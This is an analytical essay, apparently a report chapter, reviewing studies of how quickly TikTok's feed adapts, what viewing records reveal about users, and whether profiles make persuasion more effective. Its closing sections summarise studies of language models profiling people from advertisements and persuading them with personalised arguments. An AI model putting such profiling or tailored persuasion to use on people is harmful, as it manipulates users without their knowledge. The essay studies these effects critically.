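Reports of these tests usually give the speed in minutes, but a recommender system learns from reactions, and the number of reactions per minute depends on how quickly the account swipes. Suppose two feeds each shift after 60 videos. If one account spends ten seconds on each video and the other spends thirty, the first feed will shift after ten minutes and the second after half an hour, although both shifts required the same amount of evidence.

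Counting videos is also an imperfect way to measure how quickly a feed adapts. An account set up to watch chess problems may scroll through a hundred videos before a chess problem appears, and until then the system can only learn what the account skips. A late shift in the feed may therefore mean that the topic is rare, even if the system learns quickly.

### The Wall Street Journal's bots

The best-known early test is a Wall Street Journal experiment with more than 100 bots, reported in *How TikTok’s Algorithm Figures Out Your Deepest Desires* (Barry, Cart and colleagues, 2021). According to *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, by the children's rights charity 5Rights, the journalists gave each bot a set of interests, which it revealed to TikTok only by pausing on related videos or watching them again.

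According to the Journal's video, as quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac, TikTok "fully learned" many of the bots' interests in less than two hours, and some in less than 40 minutes. The quoted passages don't define "fully learned" or give the number of bots that took longer.

The journalists describe in detail one bot, kentucky_96, which they had programmed to be interested in sadness and depression. The first sad video was the 15th in its feed, less than three minutes in, and the bot watched it twice. The next came 23 videos later. After about 80 videos and 15 minutes, the feed contained more videos about relationships, but the bot swiped past advice on getting over an ex and lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. By the 224th video, after about 36 minutes of watching, videos about depression and mental health outnumbered those about break-ups. From then on, 93 per cent of the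 videos in the bot's feed were about sadness or depression.

The feed first moved towards a neighbouring topic and then corrected itself, based only on what the bot watched and skipped. But this was one bot out of more than a hundred, and its interests were very narrow. TikTok replied that the bots' behaviour wasn't representative of real users. According to 9to5Mac, the feeds of bots with diverse interests also narrowed quickly.

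### Which signals have the most influence

In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) called the Journal's work interesting but "not strictly scientific". They ran their own bots in pairs in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair took an action, such as liking certain posts, while the other scrolled through the same number of posts at the same pace.

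Boeker and Urman also ran pairs in which neither account did anything, and on average 66 to 70 per cent of the posts in the two feeds still differed. They looked for differences beyond this level. Because TikTok's feed contains a lot of randomness, two people who compare phones and find different videos have very little evidence that the feed has adapted to them.

Following creators had the largest effect. Liking ranks second in the paper's abstract, but watching for longer ranks slightly ahead of it in the summary of results, so it is safest to treat the two as tied. Some of the results for watching were also odd. In one comparison, a bot that watched a quarter of its chosen videos diverged from its twin faster than one that watched three quarters, although the second bot's videos grew similar to one another more quickly.

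The Journal's claim that lingering is the most important signal doesn't necessarily contradict this ranking, because its bots expressed their interests only by pausing and rewatching. The test showed that lingering is enough to shift a feed, but didn't compare it with following. Following could also have a stronger effect per action and still matter less overall, since most people follow new creators far less often than they watch videos. Boeker and Urman add that a user can withdraw a like or a follow but can't "unwatch" a video.

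### When the topic starts to rise

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of the speed. The bots' topics typically rose within the first 200 videos. EPJ Data Science published the paper in February 2026 under the same title and with the same main finding.

Baumann and colleagues ran 42 bots between June and August 2024. A third were programmed to engage with gaming videos, a third with food videos and a third with both. Each bot used TikTok through a web browser from an American address for about a week, going through roughly 500 videos a day. When a language model classified a video as on topic, the bot liked it, watched it again up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot watched 5 to 10 per cent of the video and moved on.

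The researchers looked for the onset of amplification, the point at which a bot's topic starts to rise clearly above its starting rate. They coded each video in the bot's history as 1 if it was on the topic and 0 if it wasn't, then applied a change-point method to the sequence. Suppose 4 of a bot's first 60 videos are about gaming, and 36 of the next 60. Separate averages for the two halves describe this history better than the overall average of one in three. A change-point method looks for the dividing lines that improve the description most.

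The onset came after an average of 65.7 videos for bots interested in gaming, 140 for those interested in food and 93.2 for those interested in both. Around the onset, the share of gaming videos rose by about 0.9 percentage points with each video, and the share of food videos by about 0.5. At that pace, the share would rise by 50 points in about 56 videos for gaming and 100 for food.

Baumann and colleagues equate 200 videos with about an hour and a half of browsing, or 27 seconds per video. The Journal's bot spent just under 10 seconds per video. Baumann and colleagues' own bots averaged about 50 seconds over the week, since the average video lasted 79 seconds and they watched about 64 per cent of it. They were probably faster at first, when they skipped most of what they saw.

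| Bots' interest | Average onset | At 10 seconds per video | At 27 seconds | At 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 videos | 11 minutes | 30 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Gaming and food | 93 videos | 16 minutes | 42 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Food | 140 videos | 23 minutes | 63 minutes | 117 minutes |

The same onset can therefore take minutes or a few hours. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports a different measure, state investigators' estimate that an average user is likely to become addicted in "under 35 minutes".

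These bots sent much stronger signals than most people do. They liked every video on their topic and followed its creator, and following was the most influential signal in Boeker and Urman's tests. Someone who only lingers on videos would probably have to watch more of them before the feed shifted, but Baumann and colleagues didn't test this. Their study also had no control accounts, because TikTok removed the bots that had no interests. Instead, they estimated the normal rate of each topic from the videos before the onset and from bots with the other interest. In five of the gaming runs, for example, food made up 2.3 to 3.6 per cent of the feed.

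### Where the rise stops

Over the week, gaming videos made up 67.4 per cent of what gaming bots saw, and food videos made up 52.3 per cent of what food bots saw. For bots with both interests, the two topics together made up 67.2 per cent. So about a third to a half of the videos were on other subjects, even though the bots kept skipping such videos.

The system seems to have mixed gaming videos with other videos at a nearly constant rate. The chance that the next video would be about gaming was 68.4 per cent after a gaming video and 67 per cent after a video about something else, so the average run of gaming videos was only about three long. This doesn't fit very well with the rabbit hole that critics often describe in feeds like this, in which one video leads to another of the same kind.

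The bots with two interests didn't get equal amounts of each. Later in their runs, gaming made up about 49 per cent of their feeds and food only 18 per cent. Baumann and colleagues suggest this may be because there are more gaming videos, users engage with them more, or they are easier for the system to classify.

Bots whose feeds contained more of their topic also saw fewer new hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 for gaming. Part of this correlation is almost automatic because videos on one subject tend to share hashtags, so it is weak evidence that people with focused feeds see a narrower range of ideas.

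### Sports betting from almost nothing

Kaplan and colleagues tested the mobile app, which most people use, with weaker signals. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos from the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching the ones on its topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. The accounts didn't like any videos or follow anyone.

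| Topic | Share of 200 videos, interested account | Share of 200 videos, account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

The most striking result is for sports betting, which reached the same share of the feed as cooking, about thirty times its normal level, even though TikTok's guidelines restrict gambling content. However, these accounts had first given the feed an explicit signal by searching, and had watched 25 videos from the search results that don't count towards the 200. The test shows how a feed responds to someone who looks for betting tips, and it may respond differently to someone who happens to pause on one.

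### Skipping and "Not Interested"

Kaplan and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when a user no longer wants to see a topic. They needed several accounts with identical histories, because feeds vary too much on their own for a before-and-after comparison of one feed to answer the question.

The researchers made these accounts by cloning. The TikTok app sends messages to the company's servers about what the user has watched and for how long. The researchers recorded these messages from one account, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. The new account then had the old one's history, although it had played none of the videos. To check that this worked, the researchers requested the next 200 recommendations for a cooking account and four clones of it, without reporting any reactions that might change the feeds. The share of cooking videos did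 not differ significantly among the five accounts, and it was well above the share in three new accounts that were not clones.

In the first experiment, two clones of a cooking account kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then marked them "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for the accounts that kept watching, 16 per cent for those that skipped and 4.75 per cent for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts that had never watched cooking videos. Because the accounts that used the button watched each video before rejecting it, the button must have had more effect than the watching.

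Even with skipping, about one video in six was still about cooking. This fits complaints like one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), from a woman who found that scrolling past ADHD videos didn't clear them from her feed. Using the button reduced cooking videos to one in 21, but TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, so some users may never find it.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with five runs for each of the three topics. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it, while others with the same history kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if the accounts that went back then saw significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it.

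| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Relapse" is a loaded word for this result, because a good feed should show more cooking videos to an account that starts watching them again. The finding is more worrying for someone who is trying to give up betting and watches betting videos one evening, because it suggests that the feed may bring the topic back. But the accounts that relapsed watched every video on the topic that came up, so the study doesn't show whether one evening would be enough. The figure for betting may also be lower because the accounts were shown few betting videos to return to.

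Kaplan and colleagues point out that an effect can be statistically significant and still disappoint users. Their automated accounts also never showed a new interest while rejecting the old one. A real person who rejects betting tips and starts watching gardening videos might clear the tips from their feed faster.

### Interests that faded

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) found that how much TikTok's feed fills with what an account watches depends heavily on the topic. The researchers assigned each account a topic (climate change, vaccination, the flat-earth theory or US politics) and a position on it. Each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its position. Starting a day later, it used the For You page for up to an hour a day for 15 days. There it reacted in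 the same way to videos that matched its position, and also to cooking videos, which the researchers had included as a neutral topic.

Over the whole period, the eight climate accounts received a total of six videos about climate change, the eight vaccination accounts received 126 on their topic, and the flat-earth accounts received 735 on theirs. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds in all three groups. The US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos. After the first day, politics made up roughly 60 to 80 per cent of their feeds, and cooking never overtook it.

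Pecher and colleagues seeded 32 other accounts with 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on one of the four disputed topics. Cooking dominated these feeds almost completely, even after they repeated the seeding on that topic three days later.

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They doubt that popularity can explain the differences, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics have both had around 20 to 30 million uses. But a hashtag's total use is a poor measure of how many new videos on a topic are available on a given day. Competition between interests could also explain much of the pattern. Cooking videos are common, so each account soon had many chances to react to them. Every reaction brought more cooking, which left less room for climate videos and fewer chances to react to them. The accounts interested in both gaming and food had a similar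 but milder imbalance. Researchers would need climate accounts that ignored cooking to separate suppression from competition, and Pecher and colleagues didn't run any.

A policy against misinformation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accounts on the accurate side of a dispute could also see few videos on their topic. Accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only two videos about vaccines in 15 days, as one would expect if TikTok restricts such material. But accounts that watched videos debunking the flat-earth theory saw an average of only eight about the theory, far fewer than the accounts that supported it.

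Most accounts interested in US politics saw mainly their own side. Four accounts that watched both sides saw more left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning ones. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported on 323 sock-puppet experiments in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, which describes the project, the team asks how to tell amplification by the algorithm from natural differences in what each party's supporters produce. The same question applies to the contrast between climate and politics, because a bot's feed depends on what people upload as well as on how TikTok ranks it.

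### Harmful videos within minutes

Campaign groups have published the most alarming timings. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers created eight TikTok accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Four of the accounts had "loseweight" in their usernames. The researchers used each account for 30 minutes. They watched any video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked it, and they skipped all other videos.

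The feed showed one of the ordinary accounts a video about suicide after 2 minutes 38 seconds, and one a video about eating disorders after 8 minutes. Across the four ordinary accounts, it showed a video about mental health or body image every 39 seconds on average.

The first two figures are the fastest single cases, so they are weak evidence that the system learns. Suppose one ordinary video in 100 mentions suicide and each of the four accounts gets through 16 videos in 2 minutes and 38 seconds. Even if the system learns nothing, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one account will meet such a video in that time. The same problem applies to a researcher's report, published on the Mozilla Foundation's website, that an account was shown content about anxiety and depression after 67 seconds. Showing a child such a video in the first few minutes may well be wrong, but it would be a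 failure of moderation rather than evidence of profiling.

The interval of 39 seconds depends on how quickly the researchers swiped and what they counted. Their categories included recovery videos and healthy advice about weight, partly because they often couldn't tell what a video's creator intended. Their best evidence that the feed adapted is that mental-health videos rose from 6 per cent of what the "loseweight" accounts saw in the first ten minutes to 27 per cent in the last ten.

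The Center also concluded that TikTok had identified the "loseweight" accounts as vulnerable and sent them more harmful content, but the Center's figures raise doubts about this conclusion.

| Videos seen in two hours of viewing | Four ordinary accounts | Four "loseweight" accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image, including weight loss | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
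| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

The "loseweight" accounts saw about twelve times as many videos about self-harm and suicide. The username seems an unlikely cause, because it would presumably have led to more videos about weight loss, yet these accounts saw far fewer videos about body image. More likely, the two sets of accounts saw different videos early on, and their likes then led TikTok to recommend different content. This could easily happen by chance with four accounts in each group. TikTok disputed the findings when Good Morning America asked about them.

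For *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International ran more than 30 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as accounts without that interest received. Researchers also ran three accounts manually and rewatched videos about mental health. Such videos made up more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes.

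Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a second round of tests in France. A researcher manually ran three accounts set up as 13-year-olds, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. Sad videos appeared in all three feeds in the first five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost everything in the feeds was about mental health, and up to half of it was sad or depressive. Videos of people expressing suicidal thoughts appeared in two of the feeds within 45 minutes and in the third within three hours.

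Amnesty then replayed parts of one account's history on new accounts, with technical help from Kaplan and a co-author. When sad videos that the original account had watched made up 4.9 per cent of the replayed history, almost 13 per cent of the next recommendations were sad, and when they made up 7.6 per cent, the figure was 16 per cent. The rest of the history consisted largely of videos that the account had skipped, so its interest in sad videos was strong even though it had seen few of them. Amnesty accurately describes the result as multiplying the original share, but this description can suggest that TikTok overreacted to a slight interest.

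The feeds responded less strongly to videos about self-harm and suicide. Sad and self-harm videos together made up at most 21.4 per cent of the recommendations to the automated accounts, a far smaller share than in the feeds the researcher operated by hand. Amnesty's explanations are that some of the original videos had disappeared by then and that a real phone may send TikTok more information. The automated part of the study used only 12 accounts.

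TikTok has told European regulators that it takes measures to keep feeds from concentrating on subjects such as weight loss, sadness and hopelessness. Amnesty found no sign of these measures in the three feeds. TikTok didn't comment on the findings before publication. Earlier in 2025, it had answered Amnesty's questions with a list of well-being measures. Amnesty said most of them were already in place during the 2023 tests.

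### An interest is not yet a weakness

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who analysed the Journal's results, said that TikTok's algorithm can learn people's vulnerabilities much faster than other platforms can. The tests can't support this claim, because the bots had no vulnerabilities. The system learned which videos each bot lingered on, and the bot whose feed filled with videos about depression was following a rule. A bot with a similar rule about gaming would have ended up with a feed full of games.

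That is an interest only in the limited sense of what a person watches. A psychologist preparing a lecture and a teenager who has begun to harm herself might watch the same sad videos and get much the same feed, although the videos could do far more damage to the teenager. To infer a trait such as proneness to depression, the system would have to tell these two viewers apart, and no sock-puppet test can check whether it does.

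However, a feed can make depression worse without detecting it. Amnesty's evidence of harm comes from interviews with young people and bereaved parents. The tests with automated accounts show that watching and skipping alone can produce a feed like the ones the interviewees describe.

Researchers could use bots to test whether a feed can learn a user's susceptibilities. They could program an account to respond to a trick instead of a topic. For example, it could watch any video that opened with a cliffhanger, whether about football or cakes, and skip videos on the same subjects that got straight to the point. If the feed came to favour cliffhangers on every subject, the system would have learned something like the susceptibility scores in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation. The test wouldn't show whether real people respond to cliffhangers so consistently.

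## What real users' records reveal, and whether a profile strengthens influence

A bot has no personality or weaknesses, so researchers need real users' records to find out what a feed can learn about people. Platforms seldom share such records with outsiders, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In a data donation study, volunteers request their copy and give it to researchers.

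Researchers can use viewing records to see how closely a feed follows someone's interests. Critics who say that feeds exploit people also need to show that these records reveal traits or weaknesses, and that knowing them strengthens influence. Researchers have mostly tested these claims on different platforms and with different people, so strong evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

### The TikTok histories of 347 people

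For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) collected volunteers' TikTok histories in early 2022. TikTok takes a few days to prepare each history file, which lists every video the person watched and when it started, along with likes, searches and follows. The researchers' website removed private messages, IP addresses and similar details on the volunteer's own device before sending anything. Volunteers received $5 for their viewing history and a dollar or two for each additional kind of data they chose to share. The payments attracted cheats, who submitted 31 copies or near-copies of histories they had already donated.

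The 347 participants supplied records of 9.2 million video views. The researchers had advertised to Americans, but slightly more than half of the participants were from Africa, and 91 per cent were 34 or younger. The participants therefore don't represent TikTok's users in general.

The files also leave out how long each person watched, so Zannettou and colleagues used the time until the next video started and treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks. A video left playing in an empty room for a minute counts as a minute of watching. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found that TikTok supplies only the last 180 days of viewing, so more recent donations may cover less time.

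### How much of the feed follows a person's interests

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same donations to estimate how many videos TikTok shows because of what it has inferred about the viewer. They took the first 1,000 videos of 220 participants and labelled each one "exploit" if it seemed to follow the person's known interests, or "explore" if it didn't. TikTok doesn't disclose why it shows a video, so the researchers relied on seven signs. For example, a video counted as "exploit" if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end.

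Slightly more than half of the videos showed at least one sign. The researchers also shuffled the videos among the participants to see how many would match by chance, and 20 per cent still showed a sign. They concluded that TikTok was following people's interests in 30 to 50 per cent of the first 1,000 videos. If the true share is x and a fifth of the remaining videos match by chance, then x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is about 38 per cent.

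The true share could be lower, because shuffling mixes videos from different countries and months. Videos in a real feed tend to share a language and the week's trends, so their hashtags would overlap more than those in a shuffled feed even if TikTok had no data on the person's interests. Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five bots with fixed, mostly random behaviour, and 31 per cent of the videos in the bots' feeds showed a sign. Using that figure in the equation lowers x to about 28 per cent, which is probably too low because TikTok may have personalised the bots' feeds too.

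The method can also miss personalisation. If TikTok shows a cyclist videos of mountain lakes because other cyclists enjoy them, the hashtags may not match anything in the cyclist's history. The "explore" videos that make up the remaining half of the feed may also include predictions of what the person will like next.

The share of "exploit" videos rose early on and was fairly stable after the first 100 videos. Part of the rise is automatic, because the first few videos have few predecessors to match. Still, the timing is consistent with Baumann and colleagues' tests on automated accounts, in which amplification typically occurred within the first 200 videos.

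Participants with the most personalised feeds liked 14 per cent of their videos, compared with 3 per cent for those with the least personalised feeds. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they treat a video's resemblance to one the user has liked as a sign of personalisation. If someone likes more videos, more of the later ones will tend to resemble a liked video, even if TikTok ignores the likes.

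The estimate may also be out of date, since the histories end in February 2022. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), bots produced shares near the bottom of the 30 to 50 per cent range, and a much lower share when they followed creators. The researchers suggest that TikTok may now explore more with new users.

### Why people watched more over time

Zannettou and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 29 minutes on TikTok on the first day in their records and about 50 minutes a day after 120 days. They counted only days when a person used the app, so someone who opened it every other day would take eight months to reach day 120.

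The study had no comparison group with a different feed, so it can't show whether the increase came from the feed learning how to keep people watching. It also included only people who had been active for at least three months. Suppose ten people join and each watches for 30 minutes a day. Five soon stop watching, while the other five increase to 50 minutes. A study of those who stayed would find a rise of 20 minutes, although the average for all ten has fallen to 25.

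Only 26 per cent of the study's participants had records reaching day 120. The researchers repeated the analysis with this group alone and found the same trend, so the shrinking sample doesn't explain it. But the repeated analysis can't correct for the people who left TikTok before the study began.

Viewing could have increased even if the recommendations did not improve. The average participant followed about 40 accounts at the start and 350 after 120 days. The records run from July 2020 to February 2022, when the pandemic was changing how much time people spent at home. Participants' friends may have joined TikTok, or watching it may have become a habit.

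The share of videos people watched to the end stayed at about 45 per cent, although the share they liked rose from 6 to 12 per cent for videos from accounts they didn't follow. One might expect people to finish more videos if the feed had simply become better at choosing them. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to predict what people will finish, or that TikTok may mix in videos people will skip, because unpredictable rewards keep them scrolling. They didn't test either explanation. People may also become choosier as they see more videos, which would hide an improvement in the recommendations.

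### How hard it is to leave a taste behind

A feed that follows people's interests might also make those interests harder to change. The Amazon study, Jonathan Rystrøm's *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tested this with its Barrier-to-Exit measure. To score a reader's interest in thrillers, for example, the measure adds up their ratings in each period, giving more weight to books that fit the category closely. The reader's normal range is their recent average score plus or minus two standard deviations. A reader has changed preference if their score goes from above this range to below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, so it is higher the longer the reader keeps rating thrillers during the change.

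The data contained about 51 million ratings by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. About 350,000 users had rated more than 20 books, and just over 50,000 of them had changed preference by this definition. After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier had grown by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over 20 years.

But the data don't show what Amazon recommended to anyone, and the barrier could have grown because different kinds of readers started posting reviews. The few observations from the early years also have a large influence on the estimated trend.

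The measure also covers only people who moved away from a category. A reader who never stopped rating thrillers highly has no Barrier-to-Exit value, so if a recommender kept all its users from moving away, there would be nothing to measure. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

### From interests to traits

Psychologists began inferring traits from online behaviour before TikTok existed. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers through their Facebook Likes for pages about musicians, products, hobbies and other subjects. They built a table of who had liked what, compressed it into 100 patterns, and used these to predict the volunteers' questionnaire answers and profile details.

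Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88 per cent of the time, and given a Democrat and a Republican, 85 per cent of the time. Choosing between two people is easier when one is known to belong to each group, so these figures don't mean that the model classified 88 or 85 per cent of individuals correctly, though they are often read that way.

Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists commonly describe it with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so the model's prediction was nearly as good as a repeat of the questionnaire. For most other traits, the model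 did about half as well as a repeat.

Even one randomly chosen Like carried some information about a person, and each additional Like added less than the one before. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a model that predicted personality from Likes with human judges. They had 86,220 volunteers complete a questionnaire, and asked people who knew them to judge their personalities. According to Stanford News (2015), with 10 Likes the model was more accurate than a work colleague, with 70 more accurate than a friend or roommate, with 150 more accurate than a family member, and with 300 more accurate than a spouse.

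The model predicted how people described themselves on a questionnaire, which covers only a small part of what a spouse knows about them. A spouse may also be right where the questionnaire is wrong, for example about how patient someone is. The comparison shows that a modest number of Likes is informative, but it doesn't show that Likes reveal more about people than their families know.

Participants in the data donation study liked roughly one TikTok video in eight, and the median participant watched about 90 videos a day. At that rate, a user would give 10 likes in about a day and 300 in about four weeks. But a like on a funny video may reveal much less than a like on a Facebook page about philosophy, which is a public statement about oneself. The calculation also leaves out watch time, which the Facebook studies didn't use.

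Later research suggests that social media behaviour predicts personality only moderately well. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between predictions from social media and the Big Five personality traits. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation between people. Predictions this accurate can help an advertiser choose an audience of a million, but they leave a great deal of uncertainty about any one person.

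### Language models as profilers

The older methods had to be trained on data from thousands of people who had also taken a personality test, but a large language model can attempt the task without this training. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five personality traits from Facebook posts about as accurately as traditional methods, though accuracy varied between demographic groups.

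Outsiders can also profile a person from their feed. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, collected more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians, who had installed a browser extension to record them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, predicted the person's characteristics from the descriptions in each browsing session, and then combined its notes from all the sessions into one profile.

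The model inferred party preference, education and employment status more accurately than guesses based on census data. It did at least as well as human judges, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Even a single session was informative. The participants didn't have to write or like anything, because Facebook's choice of advertisements already reflected what it had learned about them. Facebook stopped letting advertisers select people by political belief in 2022, but a browser extension could still recover some of this information from the advertisements alone. But these are mostly facts about a person's position in life, and they reveal little about how that person makes decisions.

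Personality is harder to infer. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), researchers gave a language model descriptions of 46 users and compared its predictions with the users' own Big Five scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two standard methods had an average error of 0.945, while assigning everyone the published population averages gave an error of 0.836. The researchers think the model was turning ambiguous behaviour into stereotypes. Their own method, which considered several interpretations of each user, produced positive correlations for four of the five traits, but none was statistically significant. The closest was extraversion, at 0.28. The study had too few users to establish how well language models infer personality in general, but it shows that a detailed and confident profile can be less accurate than assuming the user is average.

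### Advertisements matched to personality

Even an accurate profile doesn't necessarily make someone easier to influence. The best-known test is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the study used individual Likes as a substitute. To reach introverts, for example, it targeted people who had liked "Stargate" or "Computers".

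The first campaign sold beauty products to women, using some advertisements designed for introverts and others for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. Each audience saw both kinds of advertisement, so the researchers could compare a matching message with a mismatched one.

| Audience and outcome | Message | People reached | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 people |
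|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty products | Matched | 762,197 | 121 | 16 |
| Introverts, beauty products | Mismatched | 762,218 | 62 | 8 |
| Extraverts, beauty products | Matched | 814,308 | 117 | 14 |
| Extraverts, beauty products | Mismatched | 791,270 | 90 | 11 |
| Low openness, crossword app | Matched | 18,210 | 174 | 956 |
| Low openness, crossword app | Mismatched | 8,926 | 37 | 415 |
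| High openness, crossword app | Matched | 29,277 | 140 | 478 |
| High openness, crossword app | Mismatched | 27,763 | 149 | 537 |

Matched messages led to 54 per cent more purchases in the first campaign, though no more clicks. That increase amounts to only one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. In the second campaign, matching helped only with people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the message meant for them, but this difference could be due to chance.

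The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. A message about winding down after a hard day led to 15 per cent more installs than the company's usual one, which promised "intense action". But the campaign targeted only this one kind of audience, so a message that was better written could have produced the same result. Matz and colleagues report further evidence against this explanation in a supplement.

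In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook hadn't assigned the advertisements at random. Facebook tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the introverts who saw the quiet advertisement may have differed from those who saw the lively one. This could explain some or all of the difference in sales.

In the crossword app campaign, the matched message reached twice as many people low in openness as the mismatched one, and this is the audience in which matching appeared to work. The imbalance could have an innocent cause, such as the price of advertising space, but the two groups clearly didn't come from an even random split. The audiences for the beauty products were much closer in size, though Facebook could still have picked different kinds of people for each advertisement.

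Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign partly supports them, because each audience bought more after seeing the advertisement designed for it. If the software had merely found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. The results also held when the researchers adjusted for age. But the software could have found different customers within each audience, and a small initial advantage could have grown as the software learned from the first purchases.

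The campaigns are therefore good evidence that an advertiser can profit from targeting by personality on Facebook. They are weaker evidence that a matching message changes a given person's decision, because the wording and Facebook's choice of audience may both have contributed to the results. An advertiser may not care which one did, but the distinction is essential to judging whether a profile gives power over a person.

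### Personalised arguments from language models

Researchers can avoid this problem with chatbots by randomly choosing whether the model receives personal information. Francesco Salvi, who also led the experiment on sponsored books, did this with other colleagues in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In the study, 900 people held short debates with either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. Without the details, GPT-4 wasn't significantly more persuasive than a human.

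The 81 per cent combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the personal details, so it doesn't isolate personalisation. Only one version of GPT-4 was significantly better than humans, but this doesn't show that the two versions differed significantly from each other.

Larger experiments have found much smaller effects from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), a study of 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts used GPT-4 to write political messages. The messages changed people's views, but those tailored to the reader's demographics and politics were, on average, no more persuasive than untailored ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 language models with 76,977 people. Personalisation added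 less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent.

Smaller studies by Sandra Matz and others, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), were more favourable to personalisation. The studies, which had 1,788 participants in total, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched ones. But they relied heavily on participants' own ratings of the messages, and someone may find a message appealing without acting on it.

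The large experiments are the better guide to political persuasion, and they suggest that a good general argument has most of the effect of a tailored one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. A model can therefore be persuasive without knowing anything about its reader. The sponsored-books experiment doesn't contradict this, because its chatbots could tailor what they wrote and the researchers didn't test them without tailoring.

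These findings may not apply to feeds. A short list of demographic details is far less informative than months of watch times, and changing someone's opinion about a policy is different from getting them to watch another video. Information that someone likes cycling can also make a feed much more effective, even if the same person's age and party make a chatbot only slightly more persuasive.

### Matching a taste and targeting a weakness

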